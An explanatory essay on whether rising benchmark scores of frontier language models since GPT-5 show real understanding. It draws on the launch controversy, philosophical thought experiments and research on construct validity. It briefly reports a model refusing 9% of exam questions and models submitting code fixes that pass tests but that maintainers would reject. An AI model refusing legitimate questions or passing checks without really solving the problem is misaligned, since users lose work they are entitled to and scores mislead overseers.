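# Benchmark scores and genuine understanding in frontier language models since GPT-5

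## GPT-5's release and the dispute over its scores

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text, which is called pre-training, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers and outside testers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a mathematics contest marked against an answer key. It is harder to tell whether a model that scores well understands the mathematics. Researchers, companies and journalists have disputed this since August 2025, when the American company OpenAI released GPT-5 with record results and critics replied that the model understood less than the results suggested.

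Much of the dispute concerns reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. On a contest problem, for example, a model may try one approach, run into a contradiction and start again before giving a number. Developers produce this behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a grader marks the results, and training makes the steps that led to good results more likely. In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford lists reinforcement learning as one of four ways to improve a model, along with more pre-training, more computation when answering, and better tools, such as web search or a calculator. Until 2023, developers had relied mainly on pre-training ever larger models.

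The name GPT-5 also raised expectations. As the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out, GPT-2 was the first language model to write coherent paragraphs on many topics, GPT-3 was the first that users could apply to a wide range of tasks without retraining, and GPT-4 was so far ahead that competitors needed a year to catch up. GPT-5 arrived 29 months after GPT-4, and many people expected a similar leap.

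### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI presented GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 in *Introducing GPT-5*. The system combines a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them according to the type and difficulty of the request. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 94.6% without tools on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. Its previous reasoning model, o3, had scored 88.9%, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix real bugs in open-source software, OpenAI reported 74.9%. It also reported that GPT-5 pro, a version that reasons for longer, scored 88.4% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

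OpenAI ran every evaluation at the "high" setting for reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a user might experience. For SWE-bench Verified, it used only 477 of the 500 tasks. Counting the 23 missing tasks as failures would lower the score to about 71.5%, though Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called that calculation "maximally uncharitable" in *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025).

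Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made claims about GPT-5 that went well beyond its benchmark scores. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reports that he compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student at a press briefing. PBS's *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update* quotes him at the launch event saying GPT-5 was like "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". He also said that GPT-5 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it 'major upgrade' from previous models*. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Even so, the comparison to a PhD is a claim about competence, the underlying ability that a test is meant to reveal, while the scores record performance, which is what the system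 did on the test.

Independent results were less favorable to GPT-5. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. At least two people without special training solved each puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). GPT-5 scored 9.9% at $0.73 per task, while Grok 4, released a month earlier by Elon Musk's xAI, scored roughly 16% at $2 to $4 per task. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* also reported that OpenAI had not mentioned the benchmark in its presentation, although it had featured in earlier launches.

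GPT-5's lead on software tasks was small and depended on who ran the test. OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5, and Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. According to Mowshowitz, when the research organisation Epoch AI ran its own tests that month, Opus 4.1 scored 63% and GPT-5 at medium effort scored 59%. A benchmark score therefore depends on the model's settings and the software around it as well as the model itself, and a gap of half a point between two companies' announcements means very little.

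### Marcus's essay

Two days after the launch, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, published *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*. The essay covers many topics, including OpenAI's valuation and Altman's fitness to run the company. Three of its claims concern what the scores mean, and some of these could be right even if others are wrong.

Marcus argues that GPT-5 has little advantage over its competitors. He calls it "barely better than last month's flavor of the month", meaning Grok 4, and points out that it scored lower than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2. The figures largely support him. GPT-5 ranked first among the 136 models that Epoch AI then tracked on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but only by a small margin. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 150 and Grok 4 at 147.

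Marcus also argues that GPT-5 fails in the same ways as earlier models. Within hours of the release, users had found faults in a physics demonstration from OpenAI's livestream. Mathieu Acher, whose chess tests Marcus relies on, found that the model still struggled to follow the rules. Others found errors in basic reading and summarising, and generated pictures still misrepresented how parts relate to wholes. Marcus concedes that GPT-5 answered several of his first questions correctly, and that OpenAI had already fixed some early errors in counting the letters in "blueberries".

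Collected blunders show that a kind of error still occurs, but not how often, since people who post failures seldom post successes. OpenAI reported that, with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-4o, an earlier default model in ChatGPT, and in reasoning mode about 80% less likely than o3's. Mowshowitz noted that most of this improvement vanished on SimpleQA, another test of factual accuracy. He also noted that many early users had put hard questions to the fast model, not realising they needed the reasoning model. OpenAI's results weaken any inference from a list of blunders to a lack of progress, but they are consistent with Marcus's point that the old kinds of error persist, since a model can still make them less often.

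In his most ambitious claim, Marcus attributes the failures to a general weakness of neural networks, the type of program that includes language models. They do well on material that resembles their training data and badly on material that does not, he argues, and no amount of scaling has changed this. The difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. Marcus had reported a version of the problem in 1998, and he cited as further support a new study from Arizona State University, whose summary described chain-of-thought reasoning as "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. He concludes that larger models of the same design will keep failing, and he recommends systems that combine neural networks with explicit, symbolic models of the world.

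Neither a narrow lead nor a list of mistakes can establish that diagnosis. The narrow lead has a simpler explanation. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* observed that GPT-5 was not significantly bigger than its predecessors, so there was little reason to expect a leap. Wildeford thought that OpenAI would not have the computing power for a model ten times the scale of GPT-4.5, its largest step in pre-training so far, until the end of the year at the earliest. Some of the mistakes may come from gaps in training that the next version fills. Testing the claim about generalisation requires measuring how accuracy changes as questions move further from the training data, and no table of launch scores shows this.

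### The press and the Edinburgh assessment

Much of the press reached a verdict similar to Marcus's. *New Scientist* wrote that GPT-5's "modest gains" suggested a slowdown in AI, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. On Polymarket, a betting site, the implied chance that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour, which Marcus took as a measure of the disappointment. The market's rules gave Google the advantage in a tie, so the fall overstates the change in opinion, though traders had evidently expected GPT-5 to win despite that rule. More than 4,000 users petitioned OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o because they preferred it, but their preference doesn't measure what GPT-5 could do.

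The computer scientist Cal Newport offered an explanation for the pessimistic reading in an article for *The New Yorker*, which he summarised in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved so much because OpenAI made the models larger and pre-trained them on more text, but that this method brought diminishing returns after GPT-4. In his account, companies then turned to training existing models on particular kinds of task, which raised scores on particular benchmarks without a comparable gain in general usefulness. Marcus told Newport that he did not hear many companies call the 2025 models a lot more useful than those of 2024. This is one observer's impression, and Newport's summary cites no survey to support it.

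The mechanism is worth taking seriously because Wildeford, who rejected the talk of a slowdown, described nearly the same one. Benchmarks and reinforcement learning both work best on tasks with a precise specification and an answer that a grader can check. Benchmarks therefore over-represent the areas in which models improve fastest, and may suggest more progress than a broader assessment would find. Wildeford added that outsiders could not rule out contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

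Michael Rovatsos, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, wrote on 11 August in *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?* that GPT-5's main innovation seemed to be the router. OpenAI had announced no new algorithm or data, so he speculated that the reasoning model might be little more than existing models queried repeatedly and pushed to work harder. He also noted that on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions on all kinds of subjects, GPT-5 had scored at most 42%, just below the 44% reported for Grok 4. He suggested that all this might amount to an admission that language models could not improve much further.

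Rovatsos's description of language models has drawn less attention than his question about a plateau, but it bears more directly on understanding. He writes that they "just encode a humongous table of stimuli and responses". The user's prompt is the stimulus, and the model might as well look up the best response. But that description fits any program that gives fixed outputs for given inputs, including a pocket calculator, and it applies however the program produces them. A calculator that adds and a list of memorised sums would match the same table. Rovatsos himself says it may still be an open question whether these systems could ever truly reason.

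### The choice of comparison

Epoch AI reached a different verdict by comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4. It found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. For each comparison, its researchers chose benchmarks that were widely cited in the field at the time and on which the older model had struggled, then subtracted the older model's score from the newer one's. They could not use the same benchmarks for both comparisons because GPT-5's immediate predecessors already had nearly perfect scores on most of those where GPT-3 had any success.

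Epoch AI called its own approach naive and its choice of benchmarks subjective. The approach is also biased towards showing large gains in any generation, because tests on which the older model did badly leave plenty of room for improvement. The research organisation METR avoids part of this problem by estimating a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was nine seconds for GPT-3, about five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch AI put the growth at 36-fold for the earlier step and 25-fold for the later one, which was five months shorter. Before the release, Wildeford had extended the existing trend and predicted two hours and 54 minutes, with a range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, so GPT-5's result was roughly in line with a forecast that assumed no slowdown.

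Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* examined why journalists had come to believe that progress was stalling. When asked for evidence, the journalist who wrote the *New Scientist* article cited MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which GPT-3 had scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. But GPT-4's score left room for a gain of at most 14 points, so GPT-5 could not have matched the earlier 42-point jump, however capable it was. This effect, called saturation, makes any old benchmark a poor measure of later progress.

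Results on SWE-bench Verified, where models still had room to improve, support both the view that GPT-5 was a large advance and the view that it was a small one. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8% of the problems, while GPT-5 solved 65% by the figure Obsolete uses, or 74.9% by OpenAI's. GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4.1, released the same week, by only 0.4 points.

The two comparisons differ so much because companies released many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. When GPT-4 appeared, the public had little to compare it with except much older technology. By August 2025 OpenAI had released GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3, and its competitors were releasing new models almost monthly. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* remarked that frequent releases make each step small even though the total gain remains large. In a later post, Mowshowitz complained that reviewers who judged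 the leap from GPT-4 were ignoring the gains already made by the models in between.

Comparing GPT-5 with a rival model from the month before helps a customer choose a supplier, but estimating the pace of the technology requires a comparison with the previous generation. Headlines about a slowdown relied on the comparison with rivals, which can't show the pace because if all the leading companies advance at the same speed, any one company's lead stays small however fast they move. Epoch AI later reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that, with the change of pace in April 2024.

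### Scores since the launch

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen steeply. When Phan and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model answered 8% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 reached about 25% in Epoch AI's listing. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 53% even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for its successor, with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to hugobowne's notes on the exam. On that evidence, tools account for a small part of the rise. Scores also rose on ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5's result had embarrassed OpenAI. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records a score of 90.4% in July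 2026. GPT-5 ranked first of 136 models on Epoch AI's index on the day of its release and now ranks 71st of 242.

These results make it hard to argue that language models were near a ceiling in August 2025, at least on the tests people were then using to look for one. They don't settle whether Marcus's diagnosis was right, because a model's score can rise for more than one reason. The model may have seen the questions, or close variants of them, in training. Its developers may have trained it intensively on that type of problem. Or it may have acquired an ability that carries over to problems unlike any it has seen, as people ordinarily expect of someone who understands a subject. How much of the rise comes from each, and what kind of test could distinguish them?

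## What it could mean for a language model to understand

Whether higher benchmark scores reflect understanding depends partly on what "understanding" means, and researchers disagree about that. A 2022 survey asked specialists in natural-language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites these figures.

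In their account, researchers who credit models with understanding rely mostly on the models' fluent text and high scores on benchmarks built to test comprehension. Their opponents reply that the models have learned which words go together but have no experience of the things the words describe. A model can use the word "tickle" correctly without ever having felt a tickle. The opponents also point to the Eliza effect, people's tendency to see understanding in any program whose language is even faintly human. The effect is named after a 1960s chatbot.

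Mitchell and Krakauer describe a case in which benchmark scores were misleading. Each question gave a short argument, for example that felons should be allowed to vote, and two statements, such as "Grand theft auto is a felony" and its negation. The model had to pick the statement consistent with the argument. BERT, an early language model from Google, came close to human performance. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the statements helped predict the right answer. When they removed these cues from the questions, BERT's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

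Mitchell and Krakauer end by asking whether it is a category error to say that such systems understand, whether the models form concepts like those people use, and whether enormous numbers of statistical correlations could serve the same purpose without such concepts. A researcher could answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. The dispute over GPT-5 conflates at least four notions of understanding, each of which requires different evidence.

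### Four notions of understanding

In the least demanding sense, a model understands a subject if it succeeds reliably on a wide range of tasks, including tasks unlike those in its training data. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, sets two useful conditions for any real ability. Success must be reliable, which excludes isolated lucky answers, and it must not be a coincidence, which excludes answers the system got by memorising or gaming the test. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a related framework, in which an examiner chooses questions to suit the subject and judges a system by its answers and explanations. Benchmarks can supply much of the evidence for this sense of understanding, because it concerns what a system does. A single score on a fixed set of published questions is much weaker evidence than repeated success on new questions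 in varied forms.

A stricter notion of understanding requires the right internal model of the subject. Mitchell and Krakauer describe human concepts as mental models of categories, situations and events, which include knowledge of what causes what. Someone with such a model of a lever can work out what happens when the pivot moves, even if they have never seen that case, while someone who has memorised worked examples may not be able to. Questions about altered or imaginary cases are therefore good evidence of understanding, but they are indirect evidence because very different systems can produce the same outputs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes this point and proposes building plainly non-cognitive systems that match a model's benchmark results, to show that the results alone don't justify crediting the model with a cognitive ability. Benchmarks can be designed to narrow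 the possible explanations, as in the ConceptARC experiments, which ask for the rule behind a puzzle as well as its solution. Direct evidence has to come from studying the computation inside the model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a system without satisfactory internal representations may lack understanding on accounts of this kind.

A further requirement is that a model understand in the way humans do. Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as needing little data, using simple models with clear causes, and drawing on strong intuitions about how things work. A system could have an accurate internal model of a subject and still differ from people in all these respects. Evidence of humanlike understanding would be similarity in how people and models learn, which mistakes they make, and what makes a problem harder for them. A benchmark could provide some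 of this evidence if researchers recorded both groups' errors on the same questions. A high score alone is weak evidence of similarity, and a superhuman score is itself a difference from people. Mitchell and Krakauer mention AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, as a possible example of a powerful but non-human form of understanding.

Lastly, some people mean by "understanding" that words have meaning for the system itself, or that it consciously grasps what it reads. Evidence for this would have to include a theory of what gives words their meaning or produces consciousness, and facts showing that the system satisfies the theory. No benchmark could supply that evidence if a system without meaning or consciousness could give the same answers as one with them, though people dispute whether it could.

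The claims made in August 2025 involve different notions of understanding. Marcus's collection of GPT-5's blunders is evidence about whether the model succeeds reliably, and his diagnosis of neural networks is about what is inside them. Altman's comparison of GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert suggests that it understands as humans do.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued against the premise that running the right program is enough for understanding. He focused on a program that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man stormed out of a restaurant after receiving a burnt hamburger. The program could answer that he had not eaten it, though the story did not include that detail. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

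Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him how to match Chinese symbols by shape alone and which ones to hand out in response to those he receives. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call his replies answers. He gets so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, and he concludes that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either.

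The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and stores of symbols understands Chinese. Searle responds that he could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. But he assumes that a process carried out in a person's head can't have an understanding that the person lacks, which is the point in dispute. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answers that the camera would only send him more symbols, and that he could move the limbs without knowing he was doing so.

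Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts people as machines, but he denies that a program is sufficient for thinking by itself, whatever is running it. His argument assumes from the start that the program performs perfectly, so even a perfect score by GPT-5 on every benchmark would neither strengthen nor weaken his conclusion.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block attacked a different premise, that the ability to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says is enough for intelligence. The idea descends from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations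 that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine would never give a foolish reply, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's moves are excellent, but they are not evidence that he is good at chess. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes.

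Nobody could build the machine, and the size of the table shows why. Suppose it needs one entry for every possible exchange of 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 20,000. There are 20,000 choices for each word, so the number of entries is

20,000^100 = (2 × 10^4)^100 = 2^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^430.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each atom held one entry, the table would cover exchanges of only 18 words. Block mentions Basic English, a simplified form of English with 850 words. Even with that vocabulary, the full table would need about 10^293 entries.

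Most of these strings are nonsense, so the count is too high for a table of sensible conversations. Block assumes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, a figure he admits is arbitrary. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations for an hour of 100 sentences, and 10^75 for an exchange of just five sentences, or 100 words. The Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. Block replies that his machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is fair for his purpose, but his example can't describe any system that exists.

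The arithmetic also applies to Rovatsos's picture of a language model as a huge table. A vocabulary of 20,000 words yields eight trillion three-word strings, while large models have billions to trillions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A model that can hold an open-ended conversation must therefore compute its replies from something far more compact than a list. A published benchmark is much smaller, and a table with 500 entries would earn a perfect score on SWE-bench Verified. Pure lookup could therefore explain success on questions the model has already seen, but not wide success on new ones.

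The open question is what kind of compressed rule a model uses. A table of sums for every pair of numbers up to ten digits long would need 10^20 entries. The method children learn needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. BERT's reliance on "not" was also a compressed rule, and a very short one, but it worked only while the questions contained the telltale words. A model may have more than one rule at a time. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. They found that the network had formed a general method while memorised answers were still interfering with its results, and that further training removed those answers.

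### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a person can use e to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. A system that has only seen expressions, they argue, has nothing from which to learn the intents.

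In their illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how one speaker will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well, and when the remaining speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages got that reply before. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer, since it can't connect the words to sticks or bears.

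Bender and Koller, unlike Searle, predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They put the bear question to GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" That shows GPT-2's limits in 2019 but can't establish what later models would do. They also argue that more text wouldn't be enough, because people constantly have new things to express and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This argument is incomplete because the octopus could instead find a compact rule that produces good replies to new messages, and the thought experiment doesn't show how much about the world such a rule could capture.

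Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from datasets in which people have labelled how sentences relate. They also concede that code often includes unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for an input, and that a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial access to the code's meaning. Reinforcement learning can supply similar access, because when a grader runs and marks a model's code, the training signal goes beyond the form of the text. The octopus argument in its original form therefore doesn't apply to a model trained this way, though how much the extra signal reveals about the world is still open to question.

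### How performance and competence come apart

A system's performance can overstate or understate its competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student may do well on a test by cheating, or panic and do badly despite knowing the material.

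BERT succeeded on a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, an essay in Melanie Mitchell's newsletter, describes another example. A system that classified skin cancers from photographs used the presence of a ruler as an important cue, and photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

A language model can have an ability and still fail a test of it. This has several causes, one of which is that the test also demands something irrelevant to the ability. Hu and Frank, in an experiment that Millière and Rathkopf describe, tested whether models were sensitive to grammar. They asked some models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also measured which sentence a model gave the higher probability. Measuring the probabilities often gave better results, because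 a model can follow a grammatical rule without being good at answering questions about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests of whether a model can track another person's false belief, where a model that can't answer in the required format may still assign the right probabilities to the possible answers.

A model may also answer wrongly because it can't do enough computation. Geiping and colleagues built a model that refines its internal state a variable number of times before answering. They gave it a sentence about someone who wanted to put glow sticks in jars "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The same model, given the same sentence, preferred "jars" after few rounds of refinement and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

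*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that sceptics usually invoke the distinction between competence and performance to discount a model's successes, though it applies equally to failures. It adds that many cognitive scientists doubt the gap between the two is absolute. If every failure can be blamed on circumstances, the claim that a model is competent can never be disproved. Circumstances should count as an explanation only if the model succeeds once the supposed obstacle is removed.

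Lampinen ran a test of this kind after other researchers reported that people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs in long nested sentences. Those researchers had given the people instructions, training and feedback, but had given the models none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. What counts as an obstacle is less clear in a dispute over analogies between strings of letters. Models did worse at these analogies when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy, while Webb and colleagues blamed the counting that the scrambled version requires. People have to count too, but it seems to give them less trouble.

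### Fair comparison with people

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) gives three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair, with examples from image recognition. He suggests using each where it fits and doesn't expect every experiment to use all three. He borrowed his method from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float unsupported, which suggests that they expect it to fall and that their clumsiness hides what they know.

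- **Limit machines like humans.** Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a program mistake one object for another. When researchers required the changes to work on programs that saw through a model of the human retina, an altered cat began to look like a dog to people as well, at least at a glance.
- **Limit humans like machines.** Some programs label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These programs must choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from a similar list agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
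- **Fit the task to each.** People recognise a picture from a small patch until the patch shrinks past a critical size, and then their accuracy collapses. Programs declined gradually on the same patches, which researchers had chosen using human subjects. On patches chosen using the programs, their accuracy collapsed too.

A fair test can also confirm that people and machines differ. Nine image-recognition networks scored at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, and Firestone could find no unfair constraint that explained the result. A fair comparison between people and language models likewise requires giving both the same instructions, practice, time and tools. If a person can use pen and paper but a model must answer at once, their scores are little evidence of which one understands the mathematics.

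Even a fair comparison leaves open what to conclude when a model succeeds by an unfamiliar method. Millière and Rathkopf warn against what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that any strategy substantially different from a human one can't be general and so isn't real competence. They consider it a form of anthropocentric bias, or judging models by human standards without good reason. If a model has learned a general method of addition that no person uses, it can still add. They propose testing whether the method is robust and extends to new cases, a test that a table of memorised sums would fail. Their argument removes one objection to crediting models with competence, but researchers still have to show that a particular model's method is general.

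Mitchell also thinks that AI works by non-human means. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is a form of "alien intelligence" and that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. She proposes adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't explain their thinking either. Her cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from his questioners.

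Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, are more doubtful about using linguists' tests on models. Linguists designed many of these tests to probe human competence, and language models don't acquire language as people do. Callegari and Simonsen compare people and models to birds and airplanes, which both fly but by different means. They accept tests of a model's performance but reject using tests of human linguistic competence to draw similar conclusions about models, which in their view have no competence in the human sense.

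Airplanes do fly, however, so the comparison is compatible with models having a linguistic competence of their own. Millière and Rathkopf would add that if competence is defined partly by how humans acquire it, models lack it by definition and no experiment could show otherwise. Callegari and Simonsen's argument about the tests is stronger. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the language abilities of humans vs large language models*, also point out that success on a task may indicate a broader ability in people without indicating it in a model. Psychologists learned what such tasks reveal about people by studying people, so a claim about a model's abilities needs comparable evidence from models.

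## When a test score supports a claim about an ability

Psychologists often measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or personality. They ask people a set of questions and treat the score as a sign of a hidden trait, called a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models and ask how well a benchmark score supports a claim about the target ability. The answer depends on the claim, just as a typing test is good evidence of how fast someone types but poor evidence of how well they write.

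Bean and colleagues describe four parts in getting from an ability to a published claim about it. The phenomenon is the ability of interest, the task is what the model has to do, the metric is the rule for scoring its answers, and the claim is what people conclude from the score. In GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the key. The claim might be that one model reasons better than another. A mistake in any part can undermine that claim.

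### Where the chain can break

A benchmark's name may suggest that it measures a single ability when it doesn't. For example, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench, found that no single underlying trait accounted for the models' responses. People may nonetheless read a HarmBench score as a measure of how well a model refuses harmful requests.

A test's tasks may require skills other than the target ability, or cover only a convenient part of it. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME contest. Contestants can't use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and success on those problems wouldn't predict success with larger numbers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and reports that some with similar designs correlated more strongly with each other than with benchmarks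 said to measure the same concept. A model's score on such a test may partly reflect how well it handles the format.

SWE-bench Verified shows that a score can be too high or too low. The model writes a fix for a bug, and a program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the whole benchmark). One task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

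Some fixes also pass the tests even though a project wouldn't want them. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models, including GPT-5, without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. That estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had merged. Some of the rejected fixes had poor style, while others broke other code or failed to solve the problem. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a model can resolve 60% of real bug reports. METR cautions that the models had only one attempt and no feedback, so the result doesn't show that they are incapable of writing acceptable code.

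Even a sound benchmark can fail to support the claim someone draws from its scores. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) criticises claims about general reasoning that rest on narrow tests, such as graduate-level exam questions. A related guide for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Olympiad mathematics, for instance, leaves much of general reasoning untested, including common sense and adaptability.

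### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often researchers attend to these problems. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these, 2,189 had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, screened out papers that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522. In a check on 50 papers, it wrongly dropped one of the nine that a person would have kept. A team of 29 experts then read the 522 papers and kept 445. For each one, an expert answered questions about how the paper defined the ability, chose the tasks, scored the answers and interpreted the results.

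About 22% of the papers did not define the ability they set out to measure. Of those that did, 47.8% dealt with an ability whose definition is contested, such as harmlessness. These figures imply that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a stated definition that most researchers would accept. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

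The figures on definitions are rough, because two experts who independently coded the same 46 papers agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined its target and 49% on whether the definition was contested. The figure on statistical tests is probably more reliable, since whether a paper reports one is a more factual matter. The review may also have missed influential benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

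Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who design benchmarks:

1. Define the ability precisely, say what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Control for other skills that the task demands, such as writing answers in a particular format.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole range of the task, for example by random sampling.
4. When reusing an older dataset, explain its limitations and compare results on the old and new versions.
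5. Check for contamination, and keep some questions private.
6. Report the number of questions and the uncertainty in the scores, and use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the models' errors to see whether they reflect a lack of the target ability or something else.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity, with reasons for each choice from definition to scoring.

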